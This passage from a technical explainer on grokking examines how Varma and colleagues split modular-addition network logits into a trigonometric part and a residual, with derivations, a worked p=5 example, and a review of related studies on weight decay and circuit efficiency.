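| D61 | 41–59% | 1.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.69 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.63 × 10⁻² | 9.60 × 10⁻² |
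| S5 | 39–85% | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.21 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.44 × 10⁻⁹ |
| S6 | 35–66% | 4.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.66 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A5 | 25–63% | 1.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.88 × 10⁻² | 7.70 × 10⁻⁴ |

As predicted, excluded loss was worse than chance on average for every group and both architectures. Contrary to prediction, restriction improved the loss considerably on S5 and made the loss tens of thousands of times worse in the transformers on modular addition. The paper nonetheless says that restriction doesn't affect performance.

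### What the restriction removes

One transformer, with a restricted loss of 1.01, accounts for nearly all of the C118 average. On C113, all four transformers got worse, with restricted losses between 0.008 and 0.040. These losses are small, but they may be very uneven across inputs. If the restricted logits depend only on a+b, a loss of 2.4 on one of the 113 possible sums would be enough to produce the C113 average.

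The restriction must have removed something other than memorised answers, because what it removed had helped the full networks on unseen pairs, where their loss was only 2.67 × 10⁻⁷.

Removing waves at the hidden layer doesn't seem to be a mistake either. The logits are very nearly weighted sums of the neurons' activity, so removing a wave in a and b from every neuron also removes it from every logit. When Nanda and colleagues restricted the neurons of their main transformer to the waves in a+b at its key frequencies, test loss fell by 77%. In four more transformers, keeping only the key frequencies in the logits lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Those networks had the same architecture and task as the networks that got worse in the later study.

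One possible explanation is that some networks have useful waves outside the listed frequencies. In *How a network learns a finite group*, the fitted waves explained only about 55% of a transformer's logits on addition modulo 113, although 98% of the variance depended on a+b. About 90% of the remainder was in 18 of the 12,769 patterns, at multiples of the frequencies the network used. Keeping only the three main frequencies lowered test accuracy from 99.77% to 97%, so the removed part evidently contributed to accuracy.

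The MLPs of Chughtai and colleagues also show signs of frequency doubling. One of them has eleven key frequencies, including 7, 22, 24, 25 and 36 and their doubles 14, 44, 48, 50 and 41. (Twice 36 is 72, which gives the same cosine as 41.) Such doubling is expected from neurons that cut off a wave below zero, because the clipped wave contains multiples of its original frequency. A doubled wave of the form cos(2ω_k(a+b−c)) also peaks at the correct label and can help on unseen pairs.

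The lists for the four C113 transformers contain no doubles, so restriction would have deleted any such waves. This is probably not the whole explanation, because three of the four MLPs also got worse, and their lists do include doubles.

The gap also shows that the share of variance explained does not always predict whether restriction lowers the loss. On C113, characters explained 95% to 98% of the variance in the transformers' logits, but restriction raised the loss. For one A5 transformer, characters explained only 25%, yet restriction lowered the loss from 0.195 to 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. This transformer's figures need some caution, because the paper lists the explained share of its embedding as 101%. The two measures can differ because variance counts all labels equally, while the loss depends mostly on the few wrong labels that come closest to the correct one.

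The main S5 network's share of 84.8% is the highest for any network in the study that wasn't doing modular addition. The other three S5 MLPs had between 39% and 60%. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the rest of the logits to imperfect multiplication. The networks' neurons can only approximate the product of two matrices, which leaves terms that depend on a or b alone. In the main network, such terms made up 77% of the variance of the neurons for the standard representation, compared with 11% for ρ(ab). The output weights can't completely separate these terms from ρ(ab), so some of them reach the logits.

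In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) describe S5 networks in a way that allows for another kind of remainder. They found that the logits depend approximately on a single combination of a, b and c, which is the identity exactly when the label is correct, much like the offset in modular addition. But the networks use the whole matrix of that combination, not just its trace. The whole matrix can give different scores to the ten labels that are one swap away from the answer, which a character always scores equally. The logits can therefore differ from any sum of characters and still follow a general rule.

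On either account, a large unexplained share of the logits need not be memorisation. In one S6 transformer, characters explained 44.5% of the logits. If most of the other 55.5% had been memorised answers, the network should have kept a low loss on its training pairs without the general solution. That loss, called the excluded loss, was 531, compared with 6.6 for equal probabilities on all 720 labels.

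## September 2023: projecting all the logits onto the trigonometric subspace

Restricted and excluded loss measure how well a network performs after part of its logits is removed. They don't measure how much of a logit comes from the generalising circuit and how much from the memorising circuit. Varma and colleagues wanted those amounts, so in an appendix they split every logit into two parts that add up to the original. They used the split mainly in the early work that led to their explanation of grokking.

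The split builds on the logit similarity that Chughtai and colleagues introduced seven months earlier, which gives one number per wave. The newer method keeps the projected vector, so every label on every input gets a trigonometric logit, and the remainder is attributed to memorisation.

### The vector and its 56 directions

The transformer in this study reads four symbols, a, +, b and =, and gives its answer after the equals sign. Its vocabulary has 115 symbols, which are the numbers from 0 to 112 and the two signs. The vector Z contains one entry for every pair (a, b) and every number c:

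Z(a, b, c) = the logit for label c on the input "a + b =".

The array of logits has p³ entries, so it leaves out any logits for the two signs. It is easy to build. Balcells's replication code runs all 12,769 inputs in a single batch, keeps the logits at the final position and drops the logit for the equals sign.

For each whole number k, a second vector of the same length describes what the trigonometric algorithm would produce with the single frequency ω_k:

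Z_ωk(a, b, c) = cos(ω_k(a+b−c)).

Since k and p−k give the same vector, k only needs to run from 1 to K. For odd p, K is (p−1)/2, which is 56 for p = 113.

These vectors are perpendicular to one another, and the proof starts by counting offsets. For a fixed pair (a, b), the offset d = a+b−c takes each value from 0 to p−1 exactly once as c runs through the labels. There are p² pairs, so each offset occurs p² times in the long vector, and the dot product of two of the vectors is

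Z_ωj · Z_ωk = p² Σ_d cos(ω_j d) cos(ω_k d).

A product of two cosines equals half the cosine of the difference of the angles plus half the cosine of their sum. The dot product is therefore

(p²/2) Σ_d [cos(2π(j−k)d/p) + cos(2π(j+k)d/p)].

When p does not divide a whole number m, the angles 2πmd/p are spread evenly around the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. When p divides m, every cosine is 1, so they add up to p. For two different numbers j and k between 1 and K, neither j−k nor j+k is a multiple of p, so the dot product is zero. For j = k, the first cosine contributes p and the second contributes nothing, so each vector has a squared length of p³/2, which is 721,448.5 for p = 113.

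The projection of Z onto all K directions is then

Z_T = Σ_k [(Z · Z_ωk) / (p³/2)] Z_ωk, with k running from 1 to K.

The entries of Z_T are the trigonometric logits, and the entries of Z_M = Z − Z_T are the residual logits. Z_T and Z_M are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of Z. For p = 113, the trigonometric part has 56 of the 1,442,897 dimensions, and the residual part has the rest.

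### Why the sum includes every frequency

Varma and colleagues include all 56 directions, although a trained network uses only a few key frequencies, because the key frequencies differ between networks and nobody knows them in advance. Among the four transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, only one of the 13 key frequencies, k = 56, appears in more than one network. Their four networks without attention used between 10 and 15 frequencies each.

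*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a small network that uses every frequency, combining the waves into a function with a single peak at the right answer. Suppose such a network gives the correct label a logit of h and every other label a logit of zero. Projecting these logits onto all 56 directions, one per frequency, gives the correct label a trigonometric logit of 112/113 of h, or about 99%. Each frequency contributes 2/113 of h, so projecting onto only five would give less than 9%, even though the network only combines the expected waves.

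Including a frequency that a network doesn't use makes little difference if the logits have almost no component along it, which seems to be the case in finished transformers. Chughtai and colleagues call a frequency "key" if its logit similarity is above 0.005. Shares of the variance are squared similarities, so 53 unused frequencies would together account for at most about 0.13% of the variance, assuming none has a strongly negative similarity. The choice of frequencies matters more earlier in training, when the final key frequencies may not yet stand out.

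### Why the residual counts as memorisation

Varma and colleagues have no formula for the memorising circuit's logits, so they define its contribution as what remains after subtracting the generalising circuit's. This relies on their hypothesis that generalising and memorising circuits are the only two families that matter for the loss in modular addition.

They then need a single number for the strength of each circuit. In their theoretical model, a network's logits are the sum of its circuits' logits, each weighted by that circuit's strength. They can't observe these weights in a real network, so they use the logit for the correct label instead, taking it once from the trigonometric logits and once from the residual logits.

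The residual includes any constant in the logits, which can't usefully be called memorisation. The constant ends up there because the 56 directions leave out k = 0, whose cosine is 1 everywhere. Adding 10 to every logit of a network raises every residual logit by 10 but doesn't change the network's probabilities or trigonometric logits. The same happens if the added amount differs from one input to the next. Chughtai and colleagues avoid this by first subtracting the average logit for each input. Varma and colleagues' definition doesn't include that step, but anyone using the definition could add it.

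### The projection as an average

The formula for Z_T contains 56 dot products between vectors with more than a million entries, but it simplifies algebraically to a few averages. The simplification holds for any classifier with a full table of logits, whatever it has learned.

Let f(d) be the average of all logits at offset d, taken over the p² entries of Z with that offset. In particular, f(0) is the average logit of the correct label over all pairs. Let m be the mean of all p³ logits. Since every offset occurs equally often, m is also the average of f(0), f(1), …, f(p−1). The trigonometric logit at offset d is then

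t(d) = (f(d) + f(−d))/2 − m,

where −d means p−d, since offsets are taken modulo p.

To prove this, group the entries of Z by offset. All p² entries with offset e are multiplied by the same cosine in the dot product, so

Z · Z_ωk = p² Σ_e f(e) cos(ω_k e).

Dividing by p³/2 gives the coefficient of Z_ωk, which is (2/p) Σ_e f(e) cos(ω_k e). To get the trigonometric logit at offset d, multiply each coefficient by cos(ω_k d) and add over k:

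t(d) = (2/p) Σ_e f(e) Σ_k cos(ω_k e) cos(ω_k d).

The product rule for cosines turns this into

t(d) = (1/p) Σ_e f(e) Σ_k [cos(ω_k(e−d)) + cos(ω_k(e+d))].

The last step is to add up cos(ω_k j) over k from 1 to K for a whole number j. If j is a multiple of p, every term is 1 and the sum is (p−1)/2. Otherwise, the sum is −1/2, because the cosines add up to zero when k runs from 0 to p−1. The k = 0 term is 1, so the other terms add up to −1. They come in equal pairs, k and p−k, and the sum from 1 to K includes one term from each pair. For example, the two waves for p = 5 in the first section added up to 2 at position 0 and −0.5 everywhere else.

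Another way to write this result is that the sum equals p/2 minus 1/2 when j is a multiple of p, and −1/2 when it is not. In the formula for t(d), the p/2 therefore appears only where e = d or e = −d, and the two halves that are subtracted add up to 1 for every e:

t(d) = (1/p) [(p/2) f(d) + (p/2) f(−d) − Σ_e f(e)].

The last sum is pm, which gives the closed form.

Each of the projection's three operations corresponds to a property of the waves. Each Z_ωk depends only on the offset, so the projection averages over all entries with the same offset. A cosine has the same value at d and −d, so the projection also averages over these two. Each cosine adds up to zero over a full cycle, so the projection removes the mean. The lists of p numbers that are symmetric in this way and add up to zero form a space of (p−1)/2 dimensions, which is also the number of waves. The 56 cosines can therefore produce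 any such list, including many that look nothing like a sum of a few waves.

### One number for the whole network

At the correct label, d = 0, so f(d) and f(−d) are the same and

t(0) = f(0) − m.

This is the mean logit of the correct label minus the mean of all logits. The network has a single value for all 12,769 pairs, and it doesn't depend on which pairs were in the training set. Computing the strength that Varma and colleagues assign to the trigonometric algorithm therefore requires no cosines, and a random sample of pairs would be enough to estimate it.

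The trigonometric logits depend only on the offset, so they are correct on either every pair or none. If t(0) is larger than every other t(d), the correct label always has the highest score. If some other t(d) is larger, a wrong label scores higher than the correct one on every pair.

The residual therefore contains all the differences between inputs. For a pair (a, b), the residual logit of the correct label is the network's logit for that label, minus f(0), plus m. Its average over the whole table is exactly m. If the logits have a mean of zero, this average is therefore zero in every network, whether or not the network has memorised anything.

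The same result holds for the other groups that Chughtai and colleagues study. They cite a theorem that the characters of a group's irreducible representations can be combined into any function that is constant on each conjugacy class, a set of elements that play equivalent roles in the group. In S5, for example, all ten rearrangements that swap two objects form one class. Projecting onto all the characters therefore averages the logits over each class. The identity is always alone in its class, so after leaving out the trivial character, which is constant, the projected logit of the correct label is again the mean correct logit minus the overall mean.

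### An example with p = 5

Suppose a classifier adds numbers modulo 5, and its logits, averaged over all 25 pairs, are 8, 3, 0, −2 and 1 at offsets 0 to 4. The overall mean is 2. The next table shows the trigonometric logits calculated from these averages and compares them with the network's logits on two of the pairs. All the numbers are invented.

| Offset d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
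| f(d) | 8 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| f(−d) | 8 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 8 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Trigonometric logit, after subtracting 2 | 6 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Network's logits on (1, 2) | 11 | 4 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Residual logits on (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Network's logits on (4, 4) | 2 | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Residual logits on (4, 4) | −4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The original formula gives the same values. The first wave's coefficient is (2/5)(8 + 3 × 0.309 + 0 + 2 × 0.809 + 0.309), or 4.34, and the second wave's is 1.66. Both waves equal 1 at offset 0, so the trigonometric logit there is 4.34 + 1.66 = 6. At offset 1, it is 4.34 × 0.309 − 1.66 × 0.809, which is zero.

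The network classifies the pair (1, 2) correctly. The correct label is 3, and its logit of 11 is the sum of 6 from the trigonometric part and 5 from the residual. The correct label for the pair (4, 4) is also 3, but the network's largest logit is for label 2, which has offset 1. The trigonometric part is still largest for label 3, where it is again 6. The network's actual logit for that label is 2, so the residual is −4.

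### What the split assumes

The algebra works for any list of p³ numbers, but interpreting the two parts as the outputs of two circuits requires five assumptions, some much safer than others.

The method's safest assumption is that a researcher can run the network on every input. This is easy for addition modulo 113. It is still manageable for S6, the largest group in the study by Chughtai and colleagues, which has 518,400 inputs and about 373 million logits. But the number of logits grows with the cube of the number of elements, and a task with longer inputs soon has too many logits to list.

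The method also assumes that the formula for the algorithm's output is known and correct. The 56 directions come from trained transformers that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, and projecting onto them does not test whether a new network works the same way. The projection also places no limit on the coefficients. The algorithm adds its cosines with positive weights, which puts a peak at the correct label, but a negative coefficient adds as much to the length of the projection as a positive one of the same size. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) cites earlier work that documents more than one mechanism for the same modular task.

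Even with the right algorithm, the formula may describe only part of a circuit's output. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* gives approximate logits for the idealised network in which every frequency contributes equally. These logits have a peak at the label a+b and half-height peaks at 2a and 2b, and peaks add where they coincide. The two smaller peaks occur equally often at every offset, so they raise every f(d) by the same amount and disappear when m is subtracted. The trigonometric part keeps only the peak at a+b and contains exactly two thirds of the variance for any odd p. The other third goes to the residual, even though this network has memorised nothing.

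The split also assumes that the circuits' logits add. Varma and colleagues build this into their simulation of grokking, which defines the network as a weighted sum of two lookup tables. In a real network, the assumption holds exactly if the circuits use separate neurons, because the logits are a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. It can fail when the circuits share neurons. For example, a neuron might pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. If one circuit sends it +1 and the other −1, the neuron would output 1 for the first circuit alone and 0 for the second alone. With both present, its input and output are both 0, although the separate outputs add up to 1.

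There is some evidence that neurons specialise. In the main transformer of Nanda and colleagues, a combination of waves at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. In the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues, 119 neurons worked on the standard representation, 7 on the sign representation and 2 were always off. These observations suggest that the parts of the generalising circuit are separate from one another. But they come from networks that had finished training, so they provide little evidence about whether that circuit shares neurons with a memorising circuit while both are active.

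Another assumption is that only two families of circuits matter. The two kinds of memorisation that Varma and colleagues distinguish do no harm, because both belong in the residual. A circuit between memorisation and generalisation, such as one following a rule that works on part of the table, would be a bigger problem. Their paper relies on there being no such circuits. In a comment under their forum post announcing the paper, one of its authors wrote that the results support this less clearly than some of their other conclusions. The author could imagine later evidence overturning it but didn't expect that.

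The hypothesis is also too weak to justify the subtraction. It covers only circuits that matter for the loss, but the residual contains everything outside the 56 directions, whether or not it affects the loss. A large constant is the simplest example of something that doesn't affect it.

Finally, the outputs of the two circuits have to be nearly perpendicular, because the projection counts any component of the memorising circuit's logits along the 56 directions as trigonometric. On the training pairs, memorised answers favour the same labels as the general rule, so they overlap with the subspace more than a random vector would, which on average has only 0.004% of its squared length there. Varma and colleagues list this overlap among the flaws of their measure.

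None of these assumptions concerns how a circuit produces its logits, and the projection can't distinguish between circuits with the same logits. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, changing a network's learning rule changed how many neurons shared the same periodic computation, from a concentrated group to almost all of them. The same intervention could redistribute a finished circuit's outgoing weights without changing test accuracy. If the logits stay the same, neither part of the split changes.

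### Three projections compared

Researchers have used three projections to isolate the trigonometric algorithm in the logits for p = 113. Nanda and colleagues used two of them, the fit of the five key cosines and the filter behind restricted loss. Varma and colleagues used the third, which projects onto all 56 cosines. The table shows how many dimensions each projection keeps, and how much of a random vector's squared length it keeps on average.

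| Projection | Dimensions kept | Share of a random vector | Requires the key frequencies | Prescribes how logits vary with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fitted cosines | 5 | 0.0003% | yes | yes |
| Trigonometric subspace | 56 | 0.004% | no | yes |
| Restricted-loss filter | 113 × 21 = 2,373 | 0.16% | yes | no |

The trigonometric subspace and the space the filter keeps both contain the five fitted cosines. Neither space contains the other, although the filter's has 42 times as many dimensions. The trigonometric subspace also includes 51 cosines at other frequencies, which the filter removes, while the filter keeps patterns that depend on the label in ways the algorithm would not produce. Each of the 56 cosine vectors either passes through the filter unchanged or is removed completely, so applying the projection and the filter in either order leaves exactly the five fitted cosines.

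Suppose a network adds 2 to the logit for label 17 on every input, perhaps because that answer was slightly more common in its training data. The filter keeps this bias because it allows each label its own constant, but projecting onto the trigonometric subspace removes it. Label 17 occurs equally often at every offset, so the bias raises every f(d) by the same amount, and subtracting the mean cancels it.

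If a network's logits contain useful doubled waves of the form cos(2ω_k(a+b−c)), the trigonometric subspace includes them automatically. The five fitted cosines and the restricted-loss filter include them only if the doubled frequencies are on the list of key frequencies.

The choice also affects what a researcher can conclude from a high score. If five fitted cosines explain 95% of the variance, that supports a specific prediction, because the other 51 symmetric waves could have been large and weren't. If it takes all 56 to explain 95%, that shows only that the logits, apart from a constant, depend almost entirely on the offset and are nearly equal for d and −d. Any other method of addition that scores labels only by their distance from the correct answer would pass this test too. The wider projection is more convenient for following a network through training, but the narrower one is a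 better test of whether the network uses the frequencies found by reverse-engineering.

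## Using the projection to explain why networks grok

In 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo asked why a generalising circuit would grow while it was still weak. Varma and colleagues argue that it grows because it needs less weight than memorisation to produce the same logits. The projection helped them develop this idea and supplied some of the evidence, but their best-known results don't rely on the projection.

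### Efficiency and the critical dataset size

In this account, a circuit is more efficient if it produces a given logit with a smaller parameter norm (the length of its weight vector). If the generalising circuit is more efficient, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one. Test accuracy lags behind training accuracy because the network learns the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one.

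Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of learned circuits. Both tables give correct outputs on the training data, but only one does on unseen inputs, and gradient descent adjusts only their strengths. A table with strength w has a norm of w^(1/κ) P, where P is its norm at strength 1 and κ describes how fast logits grow when all the weights grow together. For κ below 2, the loss is lowest when each table's strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so the generalising table, whose P is half the other's, should end up eight times as strong. Test loss fell after a delay, as in grokking. It never fell when the generalising table had the larger P, and there was no delay when gradient descent could strengthen both tables equally fast from the start.

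The account also predicts an effect of dataset size. A generalising circuit that already answers a new example correctly doesn't have to change when that example joins the training set, but a memorising circuit has to store it. Weight decay should therefore penalise the memorising circuit less than the generalising one when there are a handful of examples, and more when there are thousands. The two penalties are equal at the critical dataset size. This size shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some, because weight decay penalises both circuits by the same rule.

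### Networks with only one kind of circuit

To compare how much parameter norm each circuit needs to produce a given logit, Varma and colleagues trained networks that contained only one of the two circuits. They trained the memorising networks on random labels, which leave nothing to generalise. They trained the generalising networks on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the logit norm came from the trigonometric subspace. They varied the random starting point, the dataset size and the weight decay, and recorded each network's parameter norm and its logit for the correct label.

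Both results matched the prediction. Memorising networks needed a larger norm to reach the same logit when they had more examples to store, whereas the norm that generalising networks needed didn't depend on dataset size. Results varied a lot between starting points, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones. Varma and colleagues suggest that some sets of key frequencies are less efficient than others.

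This comparison uses the whole network's logits, and the projection only decides which networks are included. If "logit norm" means length, 95% of the length is only 90% of the squared length, so the residual can be almost a third as long as the full vector. The filter also selects for networks with few by-products in their logits. One of the accurate networks that Nanda and colleagues trained had only 64% of its variance in the key cosines, and it would probably have failed. The flat cost curve therefore describes clean trigonometric networks, which may not be typical of all networks that generalise. Passing the filter also doesn't rule out a lookup table that covers most of the inputs.

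### Two logits through one run

In an appendix, Varma and colleagues used the projection to follow the correct label's trigonometric and residual logits through one randomly picked run. By step 200, training accuracy was perfect and the parameter norm was at its peak. Over the next 1,300 steps, both logits rose while the norm fell, so the network was using its weights more efficiently. By step 1,500, the trigonometric logit was higher than the residual logit. Test loss started to fall only at about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

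The closed form of the projection makes it easier to see what these curves measure. Let T be the average correct-label logit on training pairs, U the same average on unseen pairs, α the training fraction and m the mean of all logits. The trigonometric logit of the correct label is then

αT + (1−α)U − m,

and the residual logit, averaged over the training pairs, is

(1−α)(T − U) + m.

If m is close to zero, the supposed memorisation curve is simply the gap between training and unseen pairs, multiplied by a constant.

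With a training fraction of 0.3 and m = 0, the curves cross when U reaches 29% of T. With a fraction of 0.5 or more, the trigonometric logit is higher as soon as U is positive. The crossing therefore doesn't mark when two circuits are equally strong. It does suggest that the correct label was already gaining on unseen pairs long before test loss improved, but a plot of T and U would show this without a projection.

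After step 4,000, the residual logit was close to zero and the trigonometric logit was falling, yet test loss continued to improve. Varma and colleagues attribute this to the network removing leftover memorised answers, which were raising the logits of wrong labels on unseen pairs. That is plausible, but neither curve can confirm it because both show only the correct label's logit.

### Ungrokking

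If memorisation is more efficient below the critical dataset size, a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising when most of its training data are removed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs for p = 113, then continued training them on a small subset. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but test accuracy collapsed if the subset was small enough, an effect they named ungrokking.

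These networks trained on fewer examples and no new material, unlike in the forgetting that often occurs when neural networks train on something new. The final test accuracy also went from near-perfect to near-zero within a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. On nine further tasks in modular arithmetic and permutation groups, ungrokking appeared in many cases, mostly at a point that didn't depend on weight decay.

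A network trained on the complete table has no unseen pairs, so its perfect accuracy at the start doesn't prove that it has learned a general rule. The evidence for a general rule comes from long further training on the larger subsets. The networks still answered the removed pairs correctly afterward, whereas a lookup table should gradually lose entries that training no longer supports.

### The ratio of the two logits

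Varma and colleagues used the same networks to study mixtures of the two circuits. They continued training on seven dataset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten starting points each and various strengths of weight decay. They grouped the finished networks by parameter norm and divided the trigonometric logit of the correct label by its residual logit. Within each group, this ratio rose steadily with dataset size, and it spanned six orders of magnitude in total.

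They started from generalising networks because training from scratch on so few examples takes a very long time to converge. In every case, this also gave a lower training loss than a random start, so the comparison at least used the better of the two solutions they found.

The direction of the trend supports the account, since at a fixed norm more data shifts the balance towards the generalising circuit. The size of the trend is weak evidence of relative strength, because the correct logits in such networks don't vary by a factor of a million, so one of the two terms in the ratio must be almost zero somewhere in the range. The residual approaches zero when training and unseen pairs have nearly equal logits and m is small, which is also expected of a network that generalises. The ratio is therefore not independent of test accuracy, which rose smoothly with dataset size in the same networks.

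### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and training might end with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues looked for such mixtures by training 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six networks clearly ended in what they call semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy, which reached 83% in one case.

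In many other runs, test accuracy stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before changing again. In one hand-picked run with 1,532 pairs, it rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the parameter norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a more efficient generalising circuit.

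The theory allowed for semi-grokking but didn't require it. When κ is at least 2, the best solution in the simulation gives all the strength to the more efficient table. Taken literally, this case applies to real networks with several layers, because κ is modelled on the number of layers. The formula may be too simple, or the middling accuracy may come from something other than a mixture, such as a rule that works on only part of the table. The projection was supposed to distinguish these possibilities, since test accuracy can't, but in semi-grokking runs it gave the memorising circuit large negative logits for the correct label on training pairs, which make no sense as a measure of strength.

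The critical size also varies with how a network is trained. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, but ungrokking networks reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

### Which conclusions need the projection

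Varma and colleagues describe the measure as a tool for preliminary work and some appendix results. Apart from those, they use it only for the 95% check.

| Conclusion | Evidence | Role of the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation costs more with more data | Norms and logits of networks trained on random labels | None |
| The cost of generalisation doesn't depend on dataset size | Norms and logits of networks trained on large datasets | Selects the networks |
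| The generalising circuit overtakes memorisation before test loss falls | Two logits in one run | Essential |
| More data shifts the balance between the circuits | Ratio of the two logits, and test accuracy | Essential for the ratio only |
| Networks ungrok on small datasets, whatever the weight decay | Test accuracy | None |
| Some networks semi-grok | Test accuracy | None |

If the projection proved worthless, the account would lose its most direct way of showing one circuit replacing the other, but it would keep the predictions that distinguish it from other explanations.

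### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their account is that it relies on weight decay, because Power and colleagues had already seen grokking without it. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. Grokking would then be slower with less weight decay but could still happen with none.

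In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) explain the role of weight decay differently. After a network has fitted its training data, its logits keep growing. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct logit leads the others by roughly 17, rounding removes the wrong labels from the softmax sum. The loss then becomes exactly zero, the correct label no longer provides a training signal, and learning stalls. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks trained on 40% of the pairs for p = 113 grokked without weight decay, and their weight norm rose substantially.

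Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also observed grokking with rising norms and no weight decay, and concluded that neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm can be the main cause. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites similar findings against norm-based explanations in general. These results refute the idea that the norm has to shrink. However, efficiency is how large the logits are for a given norm, and it can improve while the norm grows, so the network could still be moving towards the more efficient circuit.

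Another experiment by Prieto and colleagues fits the efficiency account quite well. When they removed the part of each update that points along the current weights, a network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without weight decay or an initial phase of memorisation. For small steps, such updates hardly change the norm of the weights, so the network can lower its loss only by getting better logits from the same norm, which is a direct search for efficiency.

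In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every step. Their networks grokked at every norm in the main range they tested, but raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value at grokking roughly doubled the time this took. In a follow-up, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Restoring the logits to their usual size removed 83% to 89% of the delay caused by a 15% higher norm. Large logits apparently slow grokking because they leave little loss to reduce. Efficiency could still determine which circuit the network ends up using, while the size of the logits determines how long that takes.

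*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes an observation that the account does not cover. Networks generalised without weight decay and then lost that ability after very long training on the same data, whereas in ungrokking the dataset is made smaller.

### Other tests of the account

Singh and colleagues also challenged the critical dataset size. They trained a network on addition modulo 107 with only 20% of the pairs, and it failed to generalise in 30,000 iterations. It generalised quickly when it learned from the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. Singh and colleagues put the critical size at about 25% of the table, well above the 12% to 16% at which Varma and colleagues saw semi-grokking, sometimes after millions of epochs. The higher figure probably reflects the shorter training. Output probabilities also contain more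 information about each example than the correct answer alone, so this success doesn't show that the generalising circuit is more efficient when a network has only the answers.

The evidence on learning speed is better. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) timed how long transformers of different sizes took to memorise random labels and to generalise on modular division. Small models generalised before they could have memorised an equivalent dataset, and their generalisation was not delayed. Larger models memorised faster, and consistent grokking began near the size where the two times were equal, though with a systematic offset. The account predicts this if grokking requires memorisation to be faster than generalisation.

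In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that grokked addition modulo 113 with networks that learned it without a delay. They switched between the two outcomes by changing the size of the initial weights. Both kinds of network learned the same Fourier features, but those that learned without a delay could be far more compressible, as measured by how much accuracy remains when the smallest weights are set to zero. The most compressible were 25 times as compressible as the original model and five times as compressible as grokked networks, but they were trained with ten times the usual weight decay, and their Fourier structure was starting to break down.

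This shows that grokking doesn't necessarily lead to the most compact encoding. It doesn't test whether generalisation is more efficient than memorisation, because both kinds of network generalise. Equally efficient networks can also differ in compressibility. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, changing the learning rule spread the same algorithm from about 154 effective neurons to 254, while the parameter norm and the correct label's lead stayed within a few percent. The two versions were therefore about equally efficient in the sense of Varma and colleagues, but the concentrated one could lose more of its weights.

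The role of weight decay remains the most contested part of the explanation. In all 14 runs with a clear delay, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found a lower weight norm at generalisation than at memorisation, and the networks whose norms fell faster grokked sooner. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier et al., 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. After fitting the data, a network with weak weight decay slowly drifts towards solutions with smaller norms. Both results are consistent with the efficiency account, but neither separates the weight norm one circuit needs from the norm another needs.

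Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive the delay without assuming two competing circuits. Their theory covers networks trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Weight decay prevents such a network from fitting its targets exactly, and the remaining error is proportionally largest in the parts of the task that its current features represent poorly. That error drives the growth of the missing Fourier features until the network answers unseen pairs correctly. The predicted delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, and experiments on an 84 by 90 grid of settings confirmed this for modular addition. The same scaling appears in linear models, which learn no features, so the timing alone can't show which mechanism causes the delay.

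## How memorised answers are counted as trigonometric

Varma and colleagues call the trigonometric and residual logits an imperfect proxy for the strengths of the two circuits because, on training pairs, both circuits give the correct label a high logit and the other labels low ones. Their outputs are therefore correlated, and the projection is likely to pick up part of what the memorising circuit produces. This would overstate the strength of the generalising circuit and understate that of the memorising one. They also point out that the correct label's logit means little on its own, since the loss depends on how far it is above the logits of the wrong labels.

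They don't estimate the size of the overlap. For an idealised memorising circuit, it can be calculated from the definition of the projection alone, and it is large.

### The overlap of a lookup table

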